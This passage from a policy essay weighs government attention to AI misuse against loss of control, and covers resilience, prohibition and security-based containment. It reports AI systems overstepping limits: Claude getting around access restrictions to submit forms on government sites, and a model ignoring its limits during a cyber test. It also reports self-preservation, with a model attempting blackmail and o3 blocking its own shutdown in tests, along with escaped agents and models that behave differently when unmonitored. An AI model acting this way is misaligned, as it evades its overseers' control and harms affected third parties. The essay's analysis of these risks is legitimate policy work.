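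In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) disclosed some milder cases. For example, Claude had got around access restrictions and submitted a sensitive form on a real website. Some of the websites involved belonged to US federal, state or local governments. Anthropic described the effects as minimal, briefed the White House and notified each agency.

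These cases are more realistic than the laboratory studies, but they are weaker evidence of why a model acted as it did, because nobody designed them to find that out. A model in a hacking test may attack the wrong target by mistake, which would be weak evidence that it resists human control.

Governments responded quickly, at least in words. Within three months of OpenAI's first disclosure, the Finnish call, China's safety framework, formal questions from the European Commission and the announcement of the Sanders and Casar bill had all mentioned escaped agents.

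This supports the view that attention follows evidence, but the events of 2025 do not. Goldstein recounts that Anthropic reported that year that a model threatened with shutdown in a safety test had tried to blackmail its creator, and that OpenAI's o3 wrote code to block its own shutdown in another test. The laboratory evidence grew stronger while leaders dropped misalignment from their summit texts. The EU's Code of Practice and California's SB 53 also came before the 2026 incidents, so some lawmakers acted without them. Heads of government seem to respond more to victims than to experiments. The 2026 incidents had victims, and they also looked like hacking, which made them easier for existing agencies to recognise.

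Public opinion is harder to connect to these decisions. Kraus cites Ipsos polls in which optimism about AI products rose between 2022 and 2024, by ten percentage points in France and Germany and four in the US, which would have made caution less attractive to politicians. The American elections of November 2026 are also hard to interpret, because voters had also heard about data centres, lost jobs and children's chatbots, so their interest in AI may not have been about escaped agents.

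### Would more attention to loss of control do harm?

The simplest defence of the present weighting is that misuse has already hurt people, whereas loss of control mostly hasn't. Uuk and colleagues acknowledge that overestimating loss of control could divert regulators from "more immediate and measurable harms". This worry is strongest for legislatures, where time is scarcer than money. Congress might pass only one major AI law in the next few years, and a law about superintelligence would do little for people who have lost their savings to AI-assisted fraud.

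The best reply is that underestimating loss of control could be much worse, because some mistakes can't be corrected afterwards. Misalignment also diverts little attention or money from other risks, since few US federal documents mention it and the UK's Alignment Project is small. Some of the work helps with those risks too, as Uuk and colleagues note of tests for persuasion and self-copying. The argument about diversion would deserve more weight if governments were spending billions on alignment and neglecting fraud, but they are far from doing so.

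### The case for resilience

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, think the usual debate puts too much emphasis on the models. They expect AI to be transformative and to keep improving quickly, but they think the pace of change will depend on how fast people and organisations adapt, which will be slower. In April 2025, two of them had argued in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* that AI is better compared to electricity or the internet than to a separate species. They expect highly capable models to stay widely available, so they think any plan that relies on every model being aligned, or on keeping models out of the wrong hands, will eventually fail. They call resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, the most neglected defence.

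Resilience is attractive because the same defenses protect a hospital from criminals and from runaway AI agents, so people who disagree about misalignment can still agree to fund it. Gruetzemacher (2026) is much more worried but makes a similar recommendation in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, and considers it politically easier than a pause. Gruetzemacher suggests automatic circuit breakers for accidents, like those that halt trading on stock exchanges, and energy-system shutdown switches that only people can physically operate. More secure supplies of food and medicine would also help, because a government will hesitate to cut off networks or power if doing so would kill many people.

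Resilience assumes that society will be able to recover. Gruetzemacher accepts that no response plan helps once regaining control has become impossible, and hopes that better security can make regaining control extremely costly rather than impossible in such cases. Whether that works depends on how capable the systems become and how soon. Timing matters because power grids and hospitals take years to strengthen, while models now change every few months. Kapoor and colleagues see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks that are easy to check and on open-ended ones, and report that expert reviewers firmly rejected research papers written by leading agents. But METR found that Anthropic's models improved faster largely because the company used AI in its own research, which suggests that agents can speed up AI development without writing good papers by themselves.

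### The case for prohibition

ControlAI, the group behind the British parliamentarians' campaign, wants governments to ban superintelligent AI. Its founder, Andrea Miotti, argues that governments should act now instead of waiting for "another warning shot" (Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*). His argument is hard to dismiss because societies usually make technology safe by learning from accidents, and that method fails if the accident that matters most is irreversible. Henry Kissinger made the same point in his last book, written with Eric Schmidt and Craig Mundie. In a passage Goldstein quotes, they write that trial and error is no strategy when there is "but a single trial".

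The best objection to a ban is that it would be hard to enforce. Legislators would have to define what they were banning, and the Sanders and Casar bill shows how easily a definition can cover models that people already use. Governments would also need to check whether their rivals were complying, and Kraus noted in 2025 that the world lacked reliable technology for this. If a ban stopped only the companies that respected it, the race would continue, led by less cautious developers.

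This objection is strong against a ban by one country but weaker against a treaty. Goldstein points out that the US and the Soviet Union contained the nuclear danger while competing over nearly everything else. Until governments reach such an agreement, Goldstein wants the leading companies to set common rules and pay for a joint research centre, while conceding that the industry now judges its own work. OpenAI's second escape came a month after the company had tightened its controls, which is a good reason not to rely on self-regulation for long.

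### Does security work cover misalignment anyway?

Perhaps the best argument for keeping the current weighting comes from computer security. A company that isolates its tests, watches its agents and protects its models' weights is safer from both thieves and misaligned models. In its October analysis of the Mythos incident, AISI (2026) said that test environments have to prevent harm whether or not a model behaves as expected. If that is right, a government can build most of the capacity it needs without settling whether misalignment is a serious danger.

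This is true of containment, and containment would probably have stopped most of the incidents of 2026. But security work usually tries to keep intruders out, while a misaligned model is already inside and has passwords and permissions because its developer wants it to do useful work. Tighter restrictions also make it less useful, so companies have a reason to loosen them. AISI evidently thought better containment left something unexplained, because it separately investigated why the model had ignored its limits. Anthropic, the model's developer, did the same in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

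Uuk and colleagues would therefore keep the analysis of misuse and of control separate, even where the tests overlap. That seems right, and it suggests a modest change in how governments weigh the two. Misuse can reasonably keep the larger budget, since people are already suffering from it. But it is harder to defend neglecting work that security agencies won't produce as a by-product, such as finding out whether a model behaves differently when its inputs suggest that nobody is monitoring it, or learning how to train a model that behaves the same either way.
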